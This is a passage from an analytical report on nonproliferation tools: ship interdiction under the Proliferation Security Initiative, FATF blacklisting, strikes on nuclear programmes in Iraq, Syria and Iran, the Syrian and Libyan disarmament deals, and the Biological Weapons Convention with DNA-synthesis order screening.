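A government can also try to stop a shipment in transit. In December 2002 a Spanish warship, acting on American intelligence, stopped the freighter So San in the Arabian Sea. Because the ship was flying no flag and appeared to have no nationality, the warship could legally board and search it. The boarding party found 15 North Korean Scud missiles under sacks of cement. But Yemen said it had bought the missiles, and no treaty or Security Council resolution forbade the sale, so the United States let the ship deliver them.

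President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) in May 2003. It has no founding treaty, headquarters or budget. The eleven founding states agreed on a statement of principles that September, and more than 100 states have since endorsed it. They promise to share intelligence, to search suspicious ships in their own ports and waters, and to consider letting other states board ships that fly their flag. China, India and Indonesia have not endorsed it, partly because they doubt that its operations at sea are legal.

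The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) does not create any new right to board ships. On the high seas, normally only the state whose flag a ship flies has authority over it, with exceptions such as piracy. The US Navy, for example, needs Liberia's consent to search a Liberian-flagged ship.

Getting that consent can take longer than the ship takes to reach port, so the United States has negotiated boarding agreements with eleven states. They include Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which have the world's largest shipping registries because foreign owners register vessels there. Under the Liberian agreement, American officials ask Liberia to confirm the ship's nationality and authorise a search. If Liberia acknowledges the request but does not answer within two hours, the officials may search the ship.

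Even when the country where a ship is registered consents to a search, boarding is dangerous if the crew resists. In 2011 an American destroyer followed the *Light*, a ship registered in Belize that officials suspected of carrying North Korean missile parts to Myanmar. Belize agreed to a search, but the North Korean captain refused. The Americans did not force their way aboard. The ship eventually turned back without delivering its cargo, and nobody outside North Korea learned for certain what it was carrying.

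North Korea does not consent to searches of its ships. Resolution 1874 requires a state that refuses a search at sea to send the ship to a convenient port for inspection, but North Korea can disobey. Interdiction is easier once a ship enters another country's waters. In 2013 Panama searched a North Korean freighter near the canal and found Cuban fighter aircraft and missile equipment under sacks of sugar. Indonesia detained the North Korean coal ship *Wise Honest* in 2018, and the United States later confiscated it. American prosecutors had a legal claim partly because the ship's operators had paid for repairs in dollars through American banks.

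The PSI's best-known success is the interception of the *BBC China*, which was carrying centrifuge parts from the Khan network to Libya in October 2003. German officials asked the ship's German owner to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto, where inspectors removed the containers. American officials credited the PSI with the seizure, which they said had helped persuade Libya to give up its programme.

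John Wolf, who then ran nonproliferation at the State Department, later said the operation was separate from the initiative. The governments involved already worked closely together, and because the owner cooperated, nobody had to board the ship at sea. Libya had also begun secret talks with Britain and the United States seven months earlier.

Supporters reply that the PSI's main benefit is preparation, because officials meet, run exercises and learn whom to call at short notice, all at little cost. In 2005 Condoleezza Rice, then secretary of state, said that PSI partners had cooperated on eleven successful efforts in nine months, but governments kept most of the details secret. Outsiders cannot tell how many of those shipments would have got through without the initiative. The boarding agreements are its clearest legal achievement, and the public record contains very few seizures that clearly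 depended on the PSI.

### How the Financial Action Task Force lists countries

Banks can isolate a country even when no government has ordered sanctions. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes. It has 40 recommendations and evaluates how well countries follow them, as Occidental College's *Blacklists Bankers and Bad Money* explains. The recommendations are not legally binding. One is to freeze assets under the Security Council's weapons sanctions.

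The FATF has about 40 members, but regional partner bodies extend its evaluations to more than 200 countries and territories. If a country scores badly, the FATF usually gives it a year to improve. If serious gaps remain, it agrees an action plan with the government and puts the country on its "grey list". It removes the country after inspectors visit and confirm that the reforms are in place. It puts the worst cases on its "blacklist" and asks all countries to apply extra checks or countermeasures to them. North Korea, Iran and Myanmar were on the blacklist in 2025.

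The FATF can list countries that have never joined it. Its first list, published in 2000, named 15 countries and territories, all of them non-members. Several governments complained that rich countries were judging them by rules they had not helped write, and the FATF later began listing members as well.

Banks respond to blacklists because of their own costs and the laws of their own countries. Suppose a German bank earns €50,000 a year from an account it holds for a small bank in a listed country. German law requires stricter checks on customers from high-risk countries, and these cost the bank €30,000 a year. If it puts the risk of being fined for missing a suspicious payment at another €25,000 a year, the account loses money and the bank closes it. The listed country's importers then find it harder to pay foreign suppliers, although no treaty required anyone to cut them off. Charities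 and families who send money home can lose their accounts in the same way.

The FATF, which Pakistan has never joined, kept the country on its grey list from 2018 to 2022. In 2020 Pakistan's parliament passed a series of laws on money laundering and terrorist financing to satisfy the FATF, and a court convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of financing terrorism. Pakistan had refused to join the NPT for half a century, but the FATF did not ask it to disarm, and prosecuting financiers is much easier for a government to accept than giving up nuclear weapons.

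### Julia Morse's study and the problem of paper laws

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, tested whether blacklisting a country changes what its government does. In her theory, a blacklist works if investors trust the organisation that publishes it and the listed country competes for foreign capital. Banks and investors then treat the list as information about risk and restrict lending, which gives the government a reason to reform.

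She compared when listed and unlisted countries made the financing of terrorism a crime to the FATF's standard. Listed countries did so sooner, and those more exposed to international markets responded more strongly. The FATF chooses which countries to list, so the comparison is not an experiment. It also gives listed countries detailed action plans and follows their progress closely, so they might pass laws faster even without pressure from banks.

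Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, add preliminary results to earlier findings that cast doubt on the market explanation, and consider other reasons why governments comply. But Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, writing for the International Monetary Fund the same year, estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. The evidence that listed countries change their laws is therefore better than the evidence on why they do so. Some ministers may act because they fear what banks will do, even if the banks would have done little.

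Listed countries may also pass laws without enforcing them, the same gap that the Peddling Peril Index found in export controls. Morse mainly measures whether countries adopt a law, so her results cannot show whether police and prosecutors use it. The FATF's own 2022 review found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but that most were much weaker at putting them into practice.

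Since 2013, the FATF has tried to correct this by grading results as well as laws. Evaluators now ask how many cases prosecutors have brought and how much money courts have confiscated. Governments can still prosecute a few prominent people to get off the list and then lose interest, but the FATF can list them again after the next evaluation. This pressure only works on countries that want foreign banks to do business with them. North Korea has been on the blacklist for more than a decade, and its hackers can steal digital currency without an account at a foreign bank.

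## Military force and negotiated settlements

A government that wants a weapon badly enough can endure sanctions, as North Korea has. Some states have therefore bombed a rival's weapons programme instead of waiting for pressure to work. The best-known attacks hit Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007, and Iran in 2025 and 2026. All three were parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at the time, so their cases show the limits of force but not how outsiders are treated. Syria was, however, outside the Chemical Weapons Convention until 2013.

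### The Charter's ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The Security Council can authorise force under Chapter VII. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", and an unfinished reactor does not amount to one. The International Court of Justice confirmed in Nicaragua v. United States that building weapons is not in itself unlawful for a state that has never promised to give them up. Fry (2008) argues in *Dionysian Disarmament* that the Security Council can still impose limits.

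Many governments accept that a state may strike first if an attack on it is imminent. The usual test comes from an 1837 dispute in which British forces crossed into the United States and burned the steamer *Caroline*, which was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state later argued that only an overwhelming need, with no time to deliberate, could justify such a raid. Lawyers call an attack preventive if the danger is still years away, and most consider it illegal.

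Defenders of preventive strikes reply that the imminence test is older than nuclear weapons. A state that waits until its enemy has a working bomb may lose the chance to act, so they would let it strike at the last moment when a strike could still succeed. Critics answer that this lets the attacker judge its own evidence, which may be wrong. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons that it no longer had. A panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General concluded in 2004 that a state could act alone against an imminent threat but should take a more distant one to the Security Council. That is little help to a threatened state if a permanent member uses its veto to protect the state's rival. The same dispute would arise over an attack on a data centre.

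The IAEA's members have declared that any armed attack on nuclear facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes" violates the UN Charter and international law. States that bomb nuclear facilities usually deny that the facilities were for peaceful purposes.

### Iraq in 1981

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel said Iraq intended to use the reactor to make plutonium for weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487.

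Scholars still dispute whether the attack slowed Iraq down. *Revisiting Osirak* (Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) uses Iraqi sources to reconstruct the programme and finds that the attack had mixed effects. Before the attack, Iraqi scientists had been exploring ways to build a weapon, but the government had no organised weapons programme. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein ordered a secret one, with far more money and staff. It relied on enriching uranium, a slower and more difficult route than plutonium, and it was badly run. Even so, Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb by 1991, when war and the inspections that followed ended the effort.

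The strike on Osirak closed one route to a bomb, and probably made the Iraqi government more determined to find another. Supporters of the strike argue that Saddam would have sought a bomb even without it, and would have had a reactor to help him. But French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been at Osirak, where he could hardly have made much plutonium unnoticed. The inspectors did not detect the enrichment programme that replaced the reactor.

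### Syria in 2007

Israel destroyed a building near Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria, on 6 September 2007. American officials said the following year that it had been a reactor built with North Korean help. Syria denied this, cleared the site and put up another building. IAEA inspectors found traces of uranium there in 2008, and the agency concluded in 2011 that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its Board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

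There is no public evidence that Syria tried to build another reactor. Unlike Iraq, it had few nuclear engineers of its own and depended on a foreign supplier. A civil war also began there in 2011. Israel did not admit to the attack for more than ten years, which made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad to avoid retaliating.

### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined on 22 June. The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. It hit seven declared facilities that had held nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Implementation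 of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

The fate of the uranium is unknown. The IAEA estimates that Iran held 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the attacks began, including 440.9 kg enriched to 60%. About 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction. To reach 60%, a plant has to remove about 988 of the other 993, and then only about four more to reach 90%, the usual level for weapons. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has said the 60% stock could yield as many as ten bombs, according to PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Iran had stored 60% uranium in tunnels at Isfahan, and satellite images later showed regular traffic at the entrance.

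Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. In September it agreed on inspection procedures, but cancelled the agreement in November, on the day the IAEA's Board demanded fuller information about the stockpile. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators held a round of talks in Geneva. The attacks damaged the entrance buildings of the Natanz enrichment plant. Iran also reported attacks on the site of its Bushehr power station, and satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor.

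Since then, inspectors have seen only Bushehr, most recently in September 2026, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran has kept them out of undamaged sites as well, including a research reactor in Tehran. In September, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council, as IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) records. In its report of 13 November, the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, and it did not know where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained uranium.

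Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspection "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The United States, Britain, France and Germany reject this. In a joint statement that Farrey delivered to the Board (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026), they said that no technical or safety reason prevented inspectors from returning and that a state could not suspend its safeguards agreement. In November the same four governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026). They have the better legal argument, since the agreement has no clause that lets Iran suspend it. But Iranian lawmakers fear that inspections help enemies find targets, which gives Iran a practical reason to hide what remains.

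Iran's nuclear chief says the country built underground sites because of the threat of attack (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). The Institute for Science and International Security has identified another fortified site, under construction inside a mountain since December 2025. It thinks the site may be for missiles but does not rule out a nuclear purpose (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026).

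The bombing of Iran did much more physical damage than the 1981 bombing of Iraq. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials have said the country is no longer enriching uranium, but nobody can verify this. Some of the uncertainty predates the attacks, because the IAEA lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021. In the earlier inequality, the attacks raised *C*, the cost of a violation, and lowered *p*, the chance that others would detect the next one.

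### Kreps and Fuhrmann on attacks

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps have written two studies of attacks on nuclear facilities. The first, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), examines when states attack. They collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities, and compared them statistically with the many pairs of states and years in which neither happened. An attack, or a serious plan for one, was more likely if the two states had fought before, if their foreign policies diverged, and if the state with the programme was highly autocratic. Counting plans as well as attacks gave them more cases and captured decisions not to attack, such as the American decision in the 1960s to leave China's programme alone.

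*Attacking the Atom* (2011) examines whether attacks on nuclear programmes work, using case histories from the Allied raids on Germany's heavy water supply in the Second World War to the Israeli attack on Syria. For each case, it judges how the programme would have developed without the attack, considering both the destruction of equipment and indirect effects, such as changes in what suppliers were willing to sell. It concludes that several attacks delayed a programme, but that the circumstances that helped would be difficult to repeat. The number of cases is small, and many of the attacks took place during wars that were damaging the target in other ways. Estimates of how long a programme would otherwise have taken are also partly guesses.

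India and Pakistan, both outside the NPT, agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They exchange lists of those facilities every January.

### The investigation at Ghouta

Syria had accepted the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war, but no treaty barred it from making or storing them until it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in 2013. Until then, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had no right to inspect it.

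The UN Secretary-General can investigate the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons in any member state, whether or not that state has joined the treaties. The General Assembly gave him this task in 1987, and the Security Council endorsed it the following year. Any member can report an attack, and the Secretary-General then assembles a team from a list of experts and laboratories that governments have nominated. The team can enter a state only with that state's consent.

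Syria asked for an investigation in March 2013, blaming rebels for an attack near Aleppo. The team, under the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström, arrived in Damascus on 18 August. Three days later, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs a few miles away. Estimates of the dead run from several hundred to more than 1,400. After several days of negotiation, the inspectors reached the area, interviewed survivors, examined rockets and took samples of blood and soil. On 16 September they reported clear and convincing evidence that surface-to-surface rockets had delivered sarin. Their mandate did not allow them to say who had fired the rockets. The United States and its allies blamed the Syrian government, which denied responsibility.

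### Threat, accession and removal

President Barack Obama had warned in 2012 that the use of chemical weapons would cross a "red line". After the Ghouta attack he prepared air strikes, then asked Congress to approve them without knowing whether it would. On 9 September 2013 his secretary of state, John Kerry, told a reporter that Assad could avoid an attack by handing over all his chemical weapons. Russia proposed the same thing within hours, and Syria accepted.

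Syria acceded to the CWC on 14 September 2013, 24 days after the attack. The American threat to bomb Syria was legally doubtful, since the United States had no authorisation from the Security Council and was not defending itself. But Russia, Syria's main ally, preferred disarmament to an American bombing campaign, so the Council could act. On 27 September it unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which obliged Syria to follow the OPCW's timetable and eliminate its chemical weapons by mid-2014. The Council promised measures under Chapter VII if Syria disobeyed, though these would have needed a further vote that Russia could veto.

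Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Convoys took them to the port of Latakia during the civil war, and Danish and Norwegian ships collected them there. Crews on an American ship in the Mediterranean neutralised the most dangerous chemicals, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest. The last declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014. No sanctions campaign or air strike has removed an arsenal that large as quickly.

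### The weapons Syria kept

Inspectors found gaps in Syria's declaration from 2014 onwards, and government forces went on using chemical weapons. They dropped chlorine, an industrial chemical that the CWC lets states keep but forbids them to use as a weapon. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base it said the aircraft had come from. Another chemical attack followed at Douma a year later.

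Russia now shielded Syria, and in 2017 it vetoed the renewal of the UN and OPCW team that was identifying the perpetrators of chemical attacks. The CWC's members then voted to let the OPCW identify them itself. By January 2026 its team had identified those responsible in seven cases, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*. In 2021 the members suspended some of Syria's rights under the convention. They could do this because Syria, once outside the convention, had joined it and was now in breach, but the suspension had very little effect on Assad. Wunderlich and colleagues describe the norm against chemical weapons in 2021 as bruised but intact, and the OPCW's members as polarised by great-power rivalry.

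Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let OPCW inspectors in. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. In June Syria added a production facility, two storage sites and munitions to its declaration, and on 9 July it regained its rights in the OPCW, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 empty bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under its supervision since 2014. A first missile was destroyed in November, according to Shatta's report for the state news agency, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

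Syria's 2013 settlement removed a large stockpile, but inspectors could verify only what the government chose to show them, and they reached much of the rest only after the government changed. Defence24 reported that only 7 of the 26 questions about Syria's original declaration had been answered, and that the other 19 might involve substantial quantities of undeclared chemicals.

### Libya's settlement of 2003

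Libya belonged to the NPT but was violating it, and, like Syria in 2013, it had not joined the CWC. In March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq, Muammar Gaddafi's government approached Britain and opened secret talks with it and the United States. On 19 December it announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Libya handed over the centrifuge parts and the bomb design it had bought from the Khan network, and American aircraft flew them to Tennessee. Libya joined the CWC within weeks and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent and more than 3,500 unfilled bombs.

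In return, Libya could expect to trade with the West again. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006, and Western oil companies came back. Gaddafi did not receive a binding promise of protection.

Officials in the Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq with persuading Libya to give up its weapons programs. Others pointed out that Libya had wanted better relations since the 1990s, and that it had already handed over two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing and agreed to compensate the families. In *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005), Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock argued that force and diplomacy worked together. By their account, the negotiators asked for a change of policy without demanding a change of government, matched each concession with a reward, and kept a believable threat in the background.

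In 2011 Gaddafi's forces advanced on rebel cities, and NATO began bombing his forces with the Security Council's authorisation. Within days, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the 2003 bargain had been a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. Rebels killed Gaddafi that October. Libya is an imperfect precedent, since Gaddafi had no working enrichment plant to trade away and fell to an uprising that a nuclear weapon might not have prevented. But governments that might disarm still have to consider what happened to him. Libya, like Syria later, had also kept some weapons hidden, and its new rulers declared undisclosed mustard shells after his fall.

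### When a threat and an offer worked together

In Libya and Syria, the outside powers demanded that the ruler give up weapons but let him stay in office. Each government could avoid the threatened punishment by complying, and each valued its own survival more than the arsenal. Syria's chemical weapons were useful to Assad, but American air strikes might have lost him the war. Inspectors could also count the weapons and ship them away, and a treaty organisation already had rules for handling them. Syria had an ally that pressed it to accept and could block any new demands in the Security Council. Both settlements dealt better with the weapons each government declared than with those it hid.

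Negotiators tried a similar exchange with Iran in June 2026. Under a preliminary agreement, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive its sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The two sides gave themselves 60 days to reach a final settlement and were to discuss a $300 billion reconstruction fund, according to American officials cited in Today.Az's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026).

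By late November the talks had stalled. The United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium stockpile and never resume enrichment, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. Iran refused to send the uranium abroad. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that fighting had resumed 15 days after the June agreement, and asked what use another agreement would be if war followed two months later. In 2013 the United States had not yet attacked Syria, which could believe that handing over its chemicals would prevent an attack. An American promise to stop is worth much less to Iran, which has already been bombed once within days of a negotiating session.

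## Biosecurity: a treaty without inspectors and the screening of DNA orders

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors like those who counted Syria's declared chemical weapons. Its parties promise never to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, but nobody has a standing right to check that they comply. A small support unit in Geneva arranges meetings and collects yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and vaccine plants, though many parties do not send one.

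Checking compliance would be hard even with inspectors. A chemical arsenal requires tonnes of agent, but a laboratory can keep a dangerous microbe in a freezer and grow more later. An inspector who finds a clean fermenter, one of the dual-use tanks on the Australia Group's control list, learns little about what it held a month earlier.

### Complaints about a party in breach

A party that suspects another can ask for a meeting of all the parties under Article V, or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. The Council may then investigate, but any permanent member can veto an investigation of itself or an ally.

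Russia was the first state to use Article VI. In October 2022 it accused the United States and Ukraine of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories and asked the Council to set up a commission. The Council rejected the request, as Longterm Wiki notes. Only Russia and China voted for it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Most governments thought the accusation baseless, so the vote is weak evidence of how the Council would treat a well-founded one.

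The Soviet programme shows how much a party to the treaty can hide. It employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that also did civilian research. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly questioned this account in 1980, but it had no right to visit the plant, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed a Security Council investigation. Western governments learned the programme's true size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Russia then agreed to exchange visits with the United States and Britain, but it never opened its main military laboratories, and the visits soon stopped.

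The UN Secretary-General can investigate the alleged use of biological weapons, as he did with chemical weapons at Ghouta, but he has no comparable power to investigate a laboratory when no use has been alleged.

### The failed protocol and the current talks

From 1995 to 2001 the parties negotiated a protocol to add the missing inspections. Governments would have declared their biodefence programmes and certain other sites, received visits, and faced investigations at short notice if another party accused them. A new organisation would have run the system. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the visits would expose American biodefence and company secrets without catching a government that hid its work. Supporters accepted that inspectors would miss some secret laboratories, but thought declarations and visits would make a large programme harder to conceal. The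 talks collapsed because few governments saw much value in a protocol that left out the country with the largest biotechnology industry.

The parties returned to the subject in December 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. Compliance and verification is one of its seven topics, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The group failed to complete its final report in December 2025, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records. Its August 2026 session also ended with only a procedural report, and the draft was in its seventh revision by the end of that month, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The last planned session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening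 of the Convention*, and a review conference follows in 2027.

In August, delegates made progress on a body to follow developments in science, but NTI describes transfer controls as still deeply contested. Some governments want easier access to biological materials and expertise, while others insist on their right to refuse sales. Developing countries have the same dispute with the supplier groups. Because the parties decide by consensus, they seem able to create a scientific review body but not an inspectorate.

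CBW Events (2026) considers it an underlying success that biological weapons have spread less widely than many commentators feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. That is plausible, though armies also have practical reasons to avoid a weapon that can infect their own side.

The BWC places its duties on governments. Over the past few decades, private companies have begun selling custom-made DNA to laboratories around the world, and a person acting without a government's support can place an order. Resolution 1540, which covers such private actors, does not mention DNA orders. The companies were the first to check their customers.

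### How a supplier screens an order

DNA synthesis is the manufacture of DNA from a written sequence. A researcher sends a supplier the sequence in a file and receives the molecule some days later. Many viruses have short genomes, so trained scientists have rebuilt a few of them without a natural sample. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) argues that almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen depends on synthetic DNA or its chemical relative, RNA. Staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wrote the paper for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington.

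Suppose a vaccine laboratory orders the gene for one protein of the smallpox virus. The supplier's software compares the order with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and finds a match. Harmless microbes share many genes with dangerous ones, so a biologist at the company then looks at what the sequence does.

Staff then confirm that the laboratory exists, that the buyer works there and that neither is on a sanctions list. Because the sequence matched, they also ask what the gene is for and whether the laboratory has the right permits. If the answers make sense, the company makes the gene. Otherwise, it can ask for more information, refuse the order or report the buyer to the police. It keeps a record of the order, the customer and the decision so investigators can trace the material later.

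If an order matches nothing, the supplier needs only the basic identity check. Free software can check the sequence, so most of the cost comes from checking customers. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210.

Suppliers took up screening after a journalist from *The Guardian* bought a fragment of smallpox DNA in 2006 and had it delivered to a London flat. Five large companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). They acted partly to ensure that any later government requirements would be well-reasoned, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The US health department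 published voluntary guidance in 2010.

### Shares of capacity and shares of suppliers

The most common estimate of the share of the industry that screens is about 80%. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese policy and technology, says that firms with roughly 80% of the world's synthesis capacity already screen voluntarily. The consortium has long used a similar estimate for its own members. Nobody seems to have published the calculation behind the 80% figure.

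*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers, under 10%, have screening that an outsider can identify. The share that screens is probably higher, because some of the others may screen without advertising it.

Both numbers can be true. If ten large companies make 80% of the world's synthetic DNA and screen it, while 190 small ones make the rest without screening it, screening covers 80% of capacity but only 5% of suppliers. The share of capacity reflects where ordinary customers buy, since most of them use large companies. But a buyer who wants to avoid screening can choose a small one, so the share of suppliers matters more for security.

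China has more suppliers than any other country. IFP counts about 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, with 33% in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. Its total is much smaller than the 700 that Zakaria and colleagues give, probably because it leaves out companies that make only short strands. ChinaTalk puts China's share at about 34%. Several of the largest Chinese suppliers belong to the consortium, so the consortium probably covers a much larger share of Chinese capacity than of Chinese companies.

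### What tests of suppliers found

A supplier that claims to screen orders may do it badly. In one test that Zakaria and colleagues describe, 36 of 38 suppliers, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested, shipped hazardous material to researchers posing as a customer.

IFP says that experts hotly debated how the researchers carried out this test. It also says that several unpublished studies, which its authors helped run or have reviewed, reached the same general conclusion, that screening across the industry is too weak to stop a determined buyer. Outsiders cannot check those studies, and Sentinel Bio funds work on screening. But the companies have little reason to exaggerate their own failings, and some say much the same. Jason Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, calls the current arrangement "largely an honor system" (Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor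 System*).

He also explains that it is unstable because screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a competitor that doesn't screen may win the sale. IFP adds that suppliers see little benefit to themselves in screening, because nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. Preventing the first case would benefit everyone, but the company that screens pays for it.

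### How many tries a buyer needs

The protection that partial screening gives depends on the share of suppliers that screen, *s*, and the share of dangerous orders that those suppliers catch, *d*. If a buyer picks a supplier at random, the chance that a dangerous order is blocked is *s* × *d*. With *s* at 80% and *d* at 95%, that chance is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.

But the buyer can try again elsewhere. If each attempt independently has a 76% chance of failing, five attempts would all fail about 25% of the time, so the buyer would get the material about three times out of four.

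| Share of suppliers that screen (each catching 95%) | One order fails | All five orders fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48% | 2% |
| 80% | 76% | 25% |
| 95% | 90% | 60% |
| 100% | 95% | 77% |

Increasing the share of suppliers that screen helps very little at first and much more as it nears 100%. A fall in the quality of screening does as much damage as a fall in coverage. If four suppliers in five screen but catch only half of dangerous orders, a buyer who makes five attempts will fail at all five only 1% of the time. The tests of suppliers suggest that *d*, the share of dangerous orders that screening suppliers catch, may be well below 95%.

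The assumption of independence can make the buyer's chances look higher or lower than they are. Suppliers that use the same software will tend to miss the same sequences, so trying a second one may add little to the buyer's chances. But a buyer who already knows which companies do not screen needs only one try.

Sharing refusals among suppliers could change this calculation. Companies now draw up their lists of dangerous sequences separately, and *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* warns that a customer could go from one company to another, hoping one will miss the order. In one scenario, every refusal goes on a shared list that all screening suppliers check. After one refusal, they all turn the buyer away, but suppliers that do not screen ignore the list. In another scenario, suppliers report refusals to the police, who stop the buyer before the next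 attempt in either half of all cases or every case.

| What happens after a refusal | Buyer succeeds within five tries, 80% of suppliers screening | The same, all suppliers screening |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 23% |
| Screening suppliers share a list | 69% | 5% |
| Police stop the buyer half the time | 38% | 9% |
| Police stop the buyer every time | 24% | 5% |

A shared list barely helps when a fifth of suppliers ignore it, but it cuts the risk by more than three-quarters when all of them take part. Reports to the police help at either level of coverage, because an arrest also prevents purchases from suppliers that do not screen. Even perfect policing leaves a 24% risk at 80% coverage, because the first supplier approached may sell without any check, leaving no refusal to report.

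IFP bases its own target on a fuller model that Sentinel Bio developed with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande. The model includes the chances that a buyer gives up before ordering, knows which suppliers to avoid, or tries again after a refusal unless the police intervene. In this model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, and the benefit grows quickly only after 50 or 60%. IFP therefore wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders by 2030, with 90% of them identifying dangerous sequences in realistic tests. The model's results depend on assumed probabilities of deterrence and arrest, for which there is very little evidence.

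ChinaTalk is more pessimistic, arguing that a single underregulated supplier can defeat the system for everyone. IFP replies that screening also deters people who cannot tell which companies screen. It compares this with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped American police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which. The comparison is useful but makes screening look more effective than it is. Car thieves steal repeatedly and will eventually take a car with a transmitter, while a person planning an attack may need to succeed only once. Buyers who compare experiences will also gradually learn which suppliers screen.

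### The American policy of November 2026

Until recently the United States relied on guidance and suppliers' promises to screen DNA orders. An April 2024 framework, described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, required scientists with federal life sciences grants to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened. But suppliers only had to declare that they did, and later tests found that some screened poorly. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement for the framework within 90 days.

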